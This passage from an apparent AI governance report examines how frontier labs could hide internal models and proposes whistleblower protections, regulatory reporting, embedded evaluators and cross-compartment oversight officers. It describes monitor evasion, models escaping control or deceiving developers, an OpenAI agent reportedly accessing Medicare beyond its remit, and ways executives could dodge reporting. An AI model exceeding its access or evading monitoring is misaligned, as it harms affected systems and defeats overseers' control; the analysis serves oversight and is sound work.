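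The case is harder to settle because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages as evidence. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and many people in his field would agree, but they are a poor choice for someone who may later need to prove that he kept a secret.

Whoever is right, the firings could frighten colleagues who don't know what is allowed. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. Wang worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This evidence is secondhand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. OpenAI says critical debate happens there every day.

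The firings didn't silence everyone. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke anonymously to Axios for its article of 24 November. If fear leads staff to talk to reporters instead of auditors, who have promised confidentiality, the company's secrets are less safe than before.

### Concerns that reveal a protected design

Some warnings are hard to give without revealing a secret. Imagine a researcher who thinks her lab's next model will be impossible to monitor and wants an outside expert's opinion. She could say any of three things:

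- "I'm worried about our monitoring." This reveals nothing, but the expert has nothing to check.
- "Our next model writes down much less of its reasoning." The expert can see the danger, but a competitor who heard this would learn that such a design works.
- An explanation of how the design works. The expert might be able to suggest a fix, but a competitor would get a promising line of research.

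Even an outsider with broad access may not be allowed to hear this researcher's concern, because it is about a model's architecture. When Anthropic agreed to let METR staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's, it told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as "model architectures", which it thought too likely to leak.

Balesni tried to get around the problem by arguing for a general rule that companies shouldn't build such models, since people can argue for a rule without describing a particular design. But outsiders can't tell from the rule which company is about to break it, and when details of a real design leak, the people who have warned about that kind of design are obvious suspects.

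The researcher could also report the design's effect without describing the design. Suppose a monitor reading the chain of thought caught 90% of planted misbehaviour in the last model but catches only 60% in the new one. These figures show the danger and reveal little about how to build the model. But they are still secret, and she can use them only if someone has run the test and let her see the result.

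Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Such rules could list the approved channels and topics and specify who decides in doubtful cases. OpenAI has said it will remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but that reassures employees only if they can tell in advance what counts as one.

### How compartments help leak investigators

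An investigator usually begins by listing everyone who knew the leaked facts, and compartments shorten that list. Of the 1,200 people at the invented company, about 114 can see any given project. If a newspaper article contains secrets from two projects, only about 11 people could have known both.

The details that make a leak or an anonymous hotline report convincing also narrow down who could have written it. If only 11 people know about a hacking model, a complaint that quotes its test scores may identify the employee who wrote it almost as well as a signature would. If the employee leaves out such details, the complaint looks like another false alarm.

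AI makes the search for a leak's source much faster. A tool that can read a company's messages and file-access logs could compare them with an article and suggest likely sources within minutes. The same records can also be used against executives. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. The system might expose an executive's hidden training run, but also the engineer who looked up the evidence to report it. Its effect therefore depends largely on who may search the logs, and for what purpose.

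### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include a death caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

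The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

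SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR. The three OpenAI researchers probably counted as covered employees, but the law would not protect a conversation with METR or Greenblatt.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

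Two older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to the government or to someone in the company who can deal with it. Since 2016, federal law has also given people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher could therefore describe a protected design to the attorney general's office, but only if she suspected that the lab was breaking the law, and a dangerous design may be legal.

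The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the failure broke no law.

Congress could also reduce the existing protection. In October 2026 Wiblin criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had privately circulated. He said the bill would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law. If a federal law overrode all of SB 53, staff would lose SB 53's protection unless the federal law replaced it.

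### A worker who knows one compartment

SB 53 would probably not help the engineer who removed the hacking model's refusals. She may not be a covered employee, because her job is to train models rather than manage their risks. A safety tester in the same compartment would be covered.

The tester would still need reasonable cause for her belief. Courts don't define that as a percentage, but a lawyer would much rather argue from the 72% that three people could reach together than from the 9% that one has alone. Even certainty might not be enough, because if a chief executive personally directs the model's attacks, there is human oversight, and the danger may fall outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

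She could look for a violation of SB 53 instead, since the law forbids labs from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But large labs give the state their assessments of the risks from internal use in confidence, so she can't see whether her lab left the model out.

Her most promising option is probably to talk to a lawyer and then to the attorney general. That office can question people in other compartments, which she can't, and it could combine reports from several employees. If she and two colleagues in other compartments each reported a 9% suspicion, their combined evidence would support a 72% suspicion, even if the three had never spoken to one another. But SB 53 would protect each of them only if their own fragment of the evidence already gave reasonable cause for concern.

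## What regulators and outside evaluators can learn

Unless an employee comes forward, regulators learn about a lab's internal models mainly from the lab's own reports. Four laws call for such reports: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They differ on whether a lab must mention a model it never releases, how soon and to whom it must do so, and whether anyone would notice if it didn't. Outside evaluators can see more than regulators because labs have invited some of them to work inside.

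### Notifying the European Commission

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52*, its online text of the rule as of July 2026, requires a lab to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The Act's explanatory notes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, link the early deadline to the fact that labs allocate computing before training starts and so can tell in advance that they will pass the threshold.

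In principle, this rule gives early notice of a large run. The lab with 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than three days, so the notice would be due no later than about 17 days into a 145-day run. The three state laws don't require an equivalent notice for a particular model still in training.

It is unclear whether the rule applies to a model the lab intends to keep for itself. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus the software and tools that let people use it. A system comes under the Act when a company puts it "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Models come under the Act when a company places them "on the market", which doesn't seem to cover a model that only its maker uses. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.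 IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, takes this narrower view.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the broader reading is more persuasive. Before staff can do much with a model, the lab has to connect it to tools, company code and other resources, which makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, another of the Act's notes, a lab that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Pistillo adds that the narrow reading would strangely cover the internal use of weak specialist models but exempt the internal use of the most capable ones. The Commission's guidelines also list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

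But Recital 97 has an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A separate article exempts models and systems made and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads the research exemption as excluding models with several purposes, but he calls the whole matter an open question.

If an executive had a hacking model made for private use, neither exception would fit it well, since breaking into people's computers affects their rights and isn't science. Location may be a better excuse. Pistillo's examples of internal use involve staff in the EU who use either the system or its output, so the lab might have no duty to notify the European Commission if the executive, the chips and everyone who sees the results are in San Francisco. Article 52 also doesn't mention versions, so if the model is a further-trained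 version of one the lab has already reported, the lab could argue that it isn't a new model.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if nobody has notified it of the model, and a panel of scientists can prompt it to do so. All of this depends on the Commission or the panel knowing that the model exists.

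The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets. As with Anthropic's risk reports, an engineer might notice that her model was missing from the list without knowing whether it should be on it.

### Summaries for three states

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office.

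This duty is to summarize assessments, not to list models, so a lab has nothing to summarize for a model it never assesses. The lab might then be breaching its own published safety framework, which has to cover internal use, and that breach would also violate SB 53. But the framework's risk review applies when a lab decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the law doesn't define "extensively", which could mean how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how heavily they rely on it. A model with eleven users might not qualify under any of these definitions, however dangerous it is.

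SB 53 is better at catching small changes to a large model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting both the original training run and any later training. Someone who takes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and trains it with another 10^24 has therefore still made a frontier model.

Access to the internal-use summaries is itself compartmentalized. The California Legislature told the office to limit access to staff with "a specific need to know" and exempted the summaries from public records law. This protects real secrets, but it also keeps the lab's own engineers from checking whether the summaries leave out a model. The law expressly lets the office pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't list the summaries among the documents the office may pass on.

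A lab that sends a misleading summary risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The small training run in the earlier example costs $1 million to $2 million in chip time, so a determined executive could budget for the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical duties on internal use. It also requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew the registration every two years. Kwon and Casper note that the state learns from registration which companies to watch but not which systems they run internally. The register will probably be most useful for finding lesser-known developers, since New York already knows about companies like OpenAI.

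Illinois followed the same template and added an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual, and the law sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that in Illinois a developer needs the state agency's agreement to send its summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set the schedule itself.

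The audit is the most promising part of the state laws because it lets an outsider examine the lab's records. An auditor who only checked whether staff followed the safety framework for each model on the lab's list would miss a model that wasn't on it. An auditor who started from the compute ledger and asked what each large job produced would have a reasonable chance of finding that model.

| Law | What a lab must report about an internal model | When | To whom | Who might notice an omission |
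|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That it has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP, if internal use counts | Within two weeks | European Commission | Staff who read the public list, or the scientific panel |
| California SB 53 | A summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment | Every three months, or as the lab chooses | Office of Emergency Services | Almost nobody outside the lab |
| New York RAISE Act | The same kind of summary | Every three months | Department of Financial Services | Almost nobody outside the lab |
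| Illinois SB 315 | The same kind of summary | Every three months, or as the agency agrees | A state agency | The annual auditor |

Congress could override much of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. According to Wiblin, the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would stop states from requiring labs to publish safety plans and tests, get independent evaluations or report incidents. That would remove Illinois's audit requirement. The bill was still a draft in October 2026, and Wiblin understood Anthropic's promised rewrite to mean only that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches.

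### Why regulators depend on the lab's own account

A regulator normally works out whether the law covers an activity, then demands information about it, then decides whether the company has complied. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for internal models. To know whether the law covers a model, the regulator needs to know how much computing went into it, what it can do and how the lab uses it, but it can demand those facts only once it knows that the law applies.

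A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Few regulators have such strong powers, but officials would still need to know whom to ask and what to ask for. A company could illegally use a powerful system internally for years and be caught only if it released the system or somebody talked.

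Labs also decide which changes to a model are big enough to report. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a lab assesses a system in January, then trains it a little more every day and connects it to new tools. By March the system can do far more, but no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. This could easily happen by accident, or because someone split up a training run to avoid a report.

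Regulators in other industries rely less on the company's own account. Kwon and Casper mention nuclear plants, where the US regulator's on-site inspectors can see monitoring data in real time. SB 53 doesn't provide for inspectors, and it places no duty on the cloud companies that rent out the chips, although their invoices would be an independent record of how much computing a lab has used. A register that regulators could inspect would also help, if someone checked it against such records.

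### The Medicare delay

A regulator might still hear of a hidden project when something goes wrong. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The total delay was between 72 and 101 days, depending on when in June the access took place. OpenAI didn't know about the access for the first 32 to 91 days, and then took another 10 to 40 days to tell Australia. The small training run in the earlier example takes 29 days, so someone could have completed two or three in a row before the Australian government heard about the access.

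Stricter reporting deadlines would shorten only the second part of the delay. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A 72-hour deadline would have forced OpenAI to act sooner no matter which day in August it learned of the access, but a 15-day deadline would have made no difference if it learned on or after 26 August.

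These deadlines might not have applied, because an agent can break into another organization's computers without causing the harm or deception that would make the break-in a critical safety incident under California law. Even if the incident had qualified, the report would have gone to a California office that has no duty under SB 53 to tell a foreign government. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models may fit better. According to Kwon and Casper, it requires labs that sign it to report "serious cybersecurity breaches" even when they never release the model.

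A hidden project would probably take longer to discover. The first people to learn of an incident might be the ones hiding the project, and they would have little reason to report it. The victim could report it, but would have to notice the intrusion and trace it to the right lab.

### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside evaluators don't have to wait for an incident or a quarterly summary. METR has probably had the widest access of any evaluator, and its work shows how much an invited outsider can find.

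After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR conduct a limited inquiry, with help from Redwood Research. According to The Wall Street Journal, people inside the company disagreed about how far the inquiry should go. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, Reuters reported in October 2026. They noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

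It is encouraging that they noticed, but they had a good idea of what the records ought to contain because they were studying a real attack that the company already knew about. If someone had removed every trace of an undeclared project from the logs before the visit, the remaining logs might have looked complete, because nobody would have expected to find records of it.

METR's other work has mostly concerned models that the labs chose to show it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public evidence about how they control their agents. This is far more than the public gets, but METR relied on each company to say which of its models was the most capable, and it could hardly test a stronger one that it didn't know about.

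According to METR (2026), the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the report. METR stated that, except where the report says otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring, but METR can vouch only for material it has seen. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR had seen some of the non-public evidence missing from the risk report Anthropic published in February 2026, but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

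Testing a lab's monitoring may be a better way to find a hidden project than testing its models, because the tester has to ask which agents the monitoring covers and could come across a group it has been set to exclude. In October 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaving agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work on part of Anthropic's monitoring in March. The evaluators were looking for weaknesses, though, and METR doesn't mention finding any undeclared work.

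Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced in October 2026, goes further. It gives METR staff "employee-like access", which according to The Wall Street Journal includes hardware, office space and internal tools and systems. They could presumably read internal discussions, see some of the jobs waiting for chips and talk informally with engineers. Of the arrangements described here, this one gives outsiders the best chance of coming across something that nobody meant to show them.

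The value of giving outside evaluators employee-level access depends on which employee's access they get. At the invented company with 12 projects, almost every employee can see only one. Three evaluators with the access of ordinary staff on three different projects would together see a quarter of the company's secrets. They would need the access of an executive or a cluster administrator to see the rest.

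An executive could also use the exclusion of model architectures to hide a project. Classing it as architecture research might keep the evaluators away from it entirely, without the executive having to lie to them. This would be harder if somebody outside the project had to approve the label.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

An evaluator who finds an undeclared project has to be able to tell someone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

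Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, but evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions.

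Companies reasonably worry that an embedded evaluator might carry secrets to a rival. Attackers can also target the evaluator. METR reported in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its access keys. The key gave access only to models that were already public, and METR believes the thief reached no sensitive information.

However, some of the precautions under discussion would make a hidden project harder to find. According to one of Reuters' sources, lab employees might watch the evaluators as they work. An engineer who would mention an odd project in private is unlikely to do so in front of a colleague. Another proposal would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would give them less chance to learn what a normal set of projects looks like.

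A company could also call a hidden project's existence confidential. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators may not publish confidential information without the lab's consent. Under OpenAI's approach, the public might learn that the company had removed something important, but not whether it was a training method or an entire model. An evaluator might be able to tell the board instead of publishing. Whether it can go to a regulator presumably depends on its contract.

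Evaluators also have to consider whether labs will invite them back. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on labs for access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

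### Which hidden projects each channel would catch

Outsiders are most likely to learn about a new model whose training run uses most of a cluster. The EU requires early notice, at least if the lab plans to release the model, and too many people would know about the run for the lab to ignore the rule safely. An embedded evaluator would probably hear about the run within days.

Further training that uses 1% of the lab's chips is much easier to keep from regulators. SB 53 covers the resulting model, but California would learn of the model only if the lab chose to assess the risk and describe it honestly. An Illinois auditor or an embedded evaluator could find the training job in the scheduler's logs if the lab let them match jobs to models. They could still miss a second version made inside an approved project, unless the lab had given them access to that project.

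Incident reports mostly reveal careless projects. If someone uses a secret model to attack other companies, a victim may discover it, as happened with Hugging Face. But using the model for political strategy or to design the next model involves no intrusion that a victim could notice.

A model can have a secret loyalty even if the lab has declared the model to every regulator and given it to every evaluator. The lab's reports could be honest if their writers didn't know about the loyalty. Regulators who read only summaries would have almost no chance of finding it, and evaluators would need access to the training data.

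## Oversight officers cleared for every project

Directors, regulators and outside evaluators struggle to ask about a project they have never heard of. One remedy is a cross-compartment oversight officer, cleared for every project. The officer could read a hacking model's test results the day the testers produced them, without asking the executive in charge. The US government has long had people in similar positions, and has also found ways to deny them access.

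### Special access programs

A special access program is a classified project with tighter rules than its classification level normally requires. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets only a few senior officials create one unless the president authorizes someone else. Each agency must keep an account of its programs, and its head or principal deputy must review every program once a year to decide whether it still needs special protection.

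The order also gives access to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors how the government handles classified information. For the most sensitive programs, an agency can limit the office's access to the director alone, but it can't exclude the director.

Congress gets its information separately, through an annual report that the Defense Department must by law send to the committees that oversee it. The report gives the cost and a short description of each special access program. The department must also notify the committees at least 30 days before starting a new program. If the secretary of defense decides that reporting some details would harm national security, he can leave them out, but he must then give them, with his reasons, to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. At most about a dozen members of Congress learn the details of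 these "waived" programs.

Those members belong to both parties and don't work for the secretary, which makes them a better check than a dozen of his own staff. But they have many other duties and can't consult most of their colleagues or outside experts. A lab that told only its board chair about a secret model would have a similar arrangement, with one person instead of a dozen.

### The President's Surveillance Program

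After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international communications without a court order if one party was a suspected member of al-Qaeda or a related group. He also authorized other activities, most of which were still secret when five agencies' inspectors general published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Bush personally decided when to tell Congress about the program. According to Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, Bush also decided every request to give access to someone who wasn't needed to operate it.

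| Person or group | Role | When they got access |
|---|---|---|
| John Yoo | Justice Department lawyer who wrote the legal opinions | October 2001 |
| John Ashcroft | Attorney general | October 2001, on the day he first certified the program |
| Four leaders of the intelligence committees | Oversight by Congress | 25 October 2001 |
| Presiding judge of the surveillance court | Approving wiretaps | January 2002 |
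| The NSA's inspector general | Checking the agency from inside | August 2002 |
| Jack Goldsmith | New head of Yoo's former office | Late 2003 |
| James Comey | Deputy attorney general from December 2003 | Early 2004 |
| Terrorism prosecutors | Deciding what evidence to give defendants | Mid-2004 |
| Jay Bybee | Yoo's supervisor | Never |
| Larry Thompson | Deputy attorney general before Comey | Never, though Ashcroft asked |

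According to a draft report by the NSA Inspector General, over 500 people had access to the program by June 2002, and 3,033 by January 2007. The NSA's program manager could eventually approve access for operational staff at the NSA, CIA and FBI. But the agency's director, Michael Hayden, needed White House permission to admit people who might question the program, namely members of Congress, judges or his own inspector general.

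Yoo worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law allows. Colleagues there normally review one another's opinions closely, but nobody else in the office knew about the program. Yoo argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally requires a court order for such surveillance, did not restrict the president here. He failed to mention the act's wartime exception, which lasts only 15 days after Congress declares war. He also described some of the program's activities inaccurately.

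Goldsmith and another lawyer, Patrick Philbin, noticed these problems after they got access in 2003. Ashcroft later wrote that until the two men explained the program to him, he had been certifying it under a "misimpression" of what some of its activities were.

In March 2004 Ashcroft was in hospital and Comey, acting in his place, refused to certify parts of the program. Gonzales and the White House chief of staff went to Ashcroft's bedside for a signature, but he refused too. Bush then renewed the program without the department's approval. Several senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign, and within a week Bush had agreed to modify or stop the disputed activities.

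The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer for the first legal assessment. He also found that the White House's limits on access had undermined the department's ability to do its legal work.

The NSA's overseers had similar trouble. In December 2003 the agency's inspector general and its deputy general counsel asked to see Yoo's opinion, and the vice president's counsel refused. Both men told the NSA Inspector General's investigators that they could oversee the program without the opinion because they could judge the program's legality themselves. The NSA also kept the president's authorization from most of the staff who carried it out, and an internal investigation found that this was a primary cause of two early violations.

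Briefing a few members of Congress didn't resolve the dispute either. On 10 March 2004 the White House called eight congressional leaders to an emergency meeting about the disagreement with the Justice Department, but invited nobody from the department. Gonzales said the leaders agreed that the program should continue. Three of them later denied there had been a consensus.

The secrecy also made the program less useful. CIA officials said too many senior managers and too few working analysts had access. The CIA's inspector general thought it might have helped to have one person who knew both the program and the agency's counterterrorism work oversee the agency's involvement.

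### Six powers an officer needs

An oversight officer at a lab would need automatic access to each new compartment from the day it opens. The lab's permission system could add her account to every new project by default and alert the board if anyone removed her. Without this, an executive can delay her access. The NSA's inspector general got access ten months after the surveillance program began, which is long enough to complete the small training run from the earlier example about ten times in a row. A lab can't grant access to classified government work on its own, so at least one officer would also need a government security clearance.

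The oversight officer also needs a list of compartments that management can add to but not shorten. Finished projects would stay on the list, marked as closed, and the board would keep its own copy. If managers can delete entries, the officer can have access to every project she knows about without being able to tell that others exist. Even a permanent list covers only declared projects, so she would have to check it against a full inventory of the lab's models.

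The power to inspect without notice would let her open files, read logs, question staff alone and run the models herself. If she had to make an appointment, people could move a model or rename a job before she arrived. Notice also takes time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says that even a "rapid" audit usually takes six to eight weeks, whereas the small training run takes 29 days.

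Surprise inspections can also expose ordinary mistakes. In 2005 the NSA's inspector general compared the phone numbers and addresses that officials had approved for surveillance with those the agency was monitoring. The agency was not monitoring some of the approved ones, and it was monitoring others because of typing errors or because nobody had removed them. Forethought suggests a more aggressive test for AI labs, in which a designated team tries to get hold of a model without safeguards or insert a secret loyalty. An officer could order such a test and see whether anyone noticed.

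Her findings should go directly to the outside directors, in meetings that the chief executive doesn't attend. Otherwise she may be reporting a hidden project to the person who is hiding it, or her report may stall on the way up, as the privacy review of Dragonfly did at Google. Reporting to the directors is less effective at a company like Meta, where the chief executive can replace them. There she would also need to report to someone outside the company, such as a regulator.

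An oversight officer's pay, budget and staff must be protected along with her job, because a chief executive who can't fire her could still leave her without the means to do her work. Only the outside directors should be able to remove her, after giving written reasons. A replacement should take over the same day so that no project goes unwatched.

Even a legal protection may not hold if nobody enforces it quickly. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without doing so. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

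The lab should record every refusal of access, including who refused and why, and automatically send the record to the board. A long delay should count as a refusal. The US Defense Department has a similar rule. The secretary can block its inspector general from investigating certain secret matters, but the inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary must explain the decision.

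Without such a record, even a thorough investigation years later may fail to establish what happened. Ashcroft had asked the White House to give his deputy and his chief of staff access to the surveillance program, but the inspectors general could not determine how hard he had pressed because he declined to be interviewed.

### What extra access costs in security

Suppose the invented company with 1,200 technical staff and 12 equal projects hires three officers and gives each of them access to everything. They add 36 pairings of a person with a project, so the expected share of secrets that a random leaker exposes becomes:

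(1,370 + 36) / (1,203 × 12) = 1,406 / 14,436 ≈ 9.7%

Before the officers arrived, it was 9.5%. The change is larger for a spy who chooses a target, because the number of people who can reveal every project rises from 10 to 13. If each has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised rises from about 18% to 23%. If the company halves the officers' risk by protecting them better than its executives, the 23% falls to about 21%.

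This is a real drawback, but the company would go from having no one to having three people who can connect any of its projects and don't report to the chief executive.

The company can reduce the security risk by limiting what the officers can take away. They could query a model without being able to copy its weights, and read training recipes only on a machine that can't export files. Gomez and colleagues list similar measures for internal auditors, including access that expires and "clean rooms", where auditors examine sensitive material under controlled conditions. However, if an officer must ask management each time to use the clean room, management can again delay her or say no.

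Officers could also misuse what they see, for example by running the hacking model for themselves, so the company should log everything they open. But executives shouldn't be able to read that log, because they could see which projects the officers are investigating. The outside directors could have someone else review it.

### Capture, overload and competence

An officer with full formal powers may still be reluctant to use them. Schuett (2023) warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that senior management can capture internal auditors. A chief executive could do this without threatening anyone. Suppose an officer holds $5 million in company shares and her report would delay a major release. If the delay cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $500,000. She may also hope for a senior job at the company later, or come to rely on briefings from the project leaders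 she is supposed to check.

Paying her a fixed salary without shares would remove the first problem. A single fixed term, followed by a ban on other jobs at the company, would help with the second. Neither would stop her from gradually adopting the project leaders' view of what counts as normal, which is a reason to let outsiders examine her work.

If the officers have too many projects to inspect properly, an executive could hide one without capturing them. Three officers who each work 1,800 hours a year could spend 450 hours on each of the invented company's 12 projects. But OpenAI has about 300 internal research projects, which would leave 18 hours for each. The officers could spend half their time on the 30 most dangerous projects, or 90 hours each, but the other 270 would get only 10 hours each. An executive who knew this would try to have a secret project classed as low-risk. The officers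 should therefore classify projects themselves and inspect some low-risk ones at random.

The officers would also have to understand what they find. The difference between an innocent experiment and a model without safeguards may be a few lines in a settings file. Documents alone can mislead. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented policies for handling security incidents in 2017 but left known flaws unpatched, which attackers then exploited.

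Few people know both AI research and auditing. Labs can find researchers among their own staff, but a researcher who becomes an officer may have to check controls she helped design. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for such cases. Officers could also borrow a specialist from outside a project and give that person access to it for one inspection, without clearing anyone else for every project.

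### One officer or several

Appointing one officer would add only one target with access to every project, but oversight would fail completely if she were co-opted, ill or wrong. With three officers, an executive who wants to hide a project has to win over or deceive all of them. Three officers chosen by the same executive might still give in together, so the outside directors should choose them, preferably from different backgrounds.

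A company very worried about spies could clear each officer for only some of its projects. The invented company could split its 12 projects into three groups of four and assign each officer two groups. Each officer would then see only eight projects, but every project would have two officers, and at least one officer would see both projects in any pair.

The weakness is that no officer could see all three projects in 64 of the 220 possible sets of three, because those sets have one project in each group. If a plan to build and run an unrestricted hacking model were split among three such projects, each officer would see only two parts of it. The officers could still discover the plan if they were free to compare notes, but then each would learn about the projects they weren't cleared for anyway. For most labs, two or three officers with full access would be simpler and probably safer.

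### Arrangements at AI labs

Internal audit is the closest ordinary companies come to this role. It dates from the 1930s and is now standard at banks and publicly traded companies. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, report to the board and are supposed to have unrestricted access to information. In a common model, the people doing the work are the first line of defence, the staff who manage risk and compliance are the second, and internal auditors are the third.

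Schuett wants frontier labs to have such a function because dangerous capabilities can appear unnoticed and labs don't seem to follow best practice in managing risk. He accepts that it would slow work down and that its value would depend on whether individual auditors can recognize bad practices.

Gomez and colleagues would have auditors examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and logs) and the decisions of the people in charge. They favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, since the lab could then restrict the most sensitive material to internal staff, or even to the chief auditor alone. Forethought similarly suggests that if a lab won't give outsiders full access, an internal team could run deeper audits for secret loyalties while outsiders run more limited ones.

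An audit function might not find a hidden project. Auditors normally work from a 12-month plan that the board approves, based on the risks the company has identified. A compartment that management has kept off every list probably won't be in that plan, so Schuett's proposal would work much better with the automatic access and permanent list described above.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks at frontier labs covered company-wide governance. Outsiders mostly tested particular models or certified particular security measures. Labs that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assign responsibility for checking how they manage the most serious risks and to report the results to the board, but they can choose who does the checking.

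Labs have people who do parts of this job. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can't independently check a policy he or she carries out, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee relies on briefings from executives. The White House accord doesn't guarantee the companies' internal control teams access to every compartment.

No frontier lab appears to have published a rule that guarantees one person access to all its projects, free of management's control. Without such a rule, an executive could cut off administrators who can see everything in practice, and the board might never hear about it.

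## Complete inventories of a lab's models

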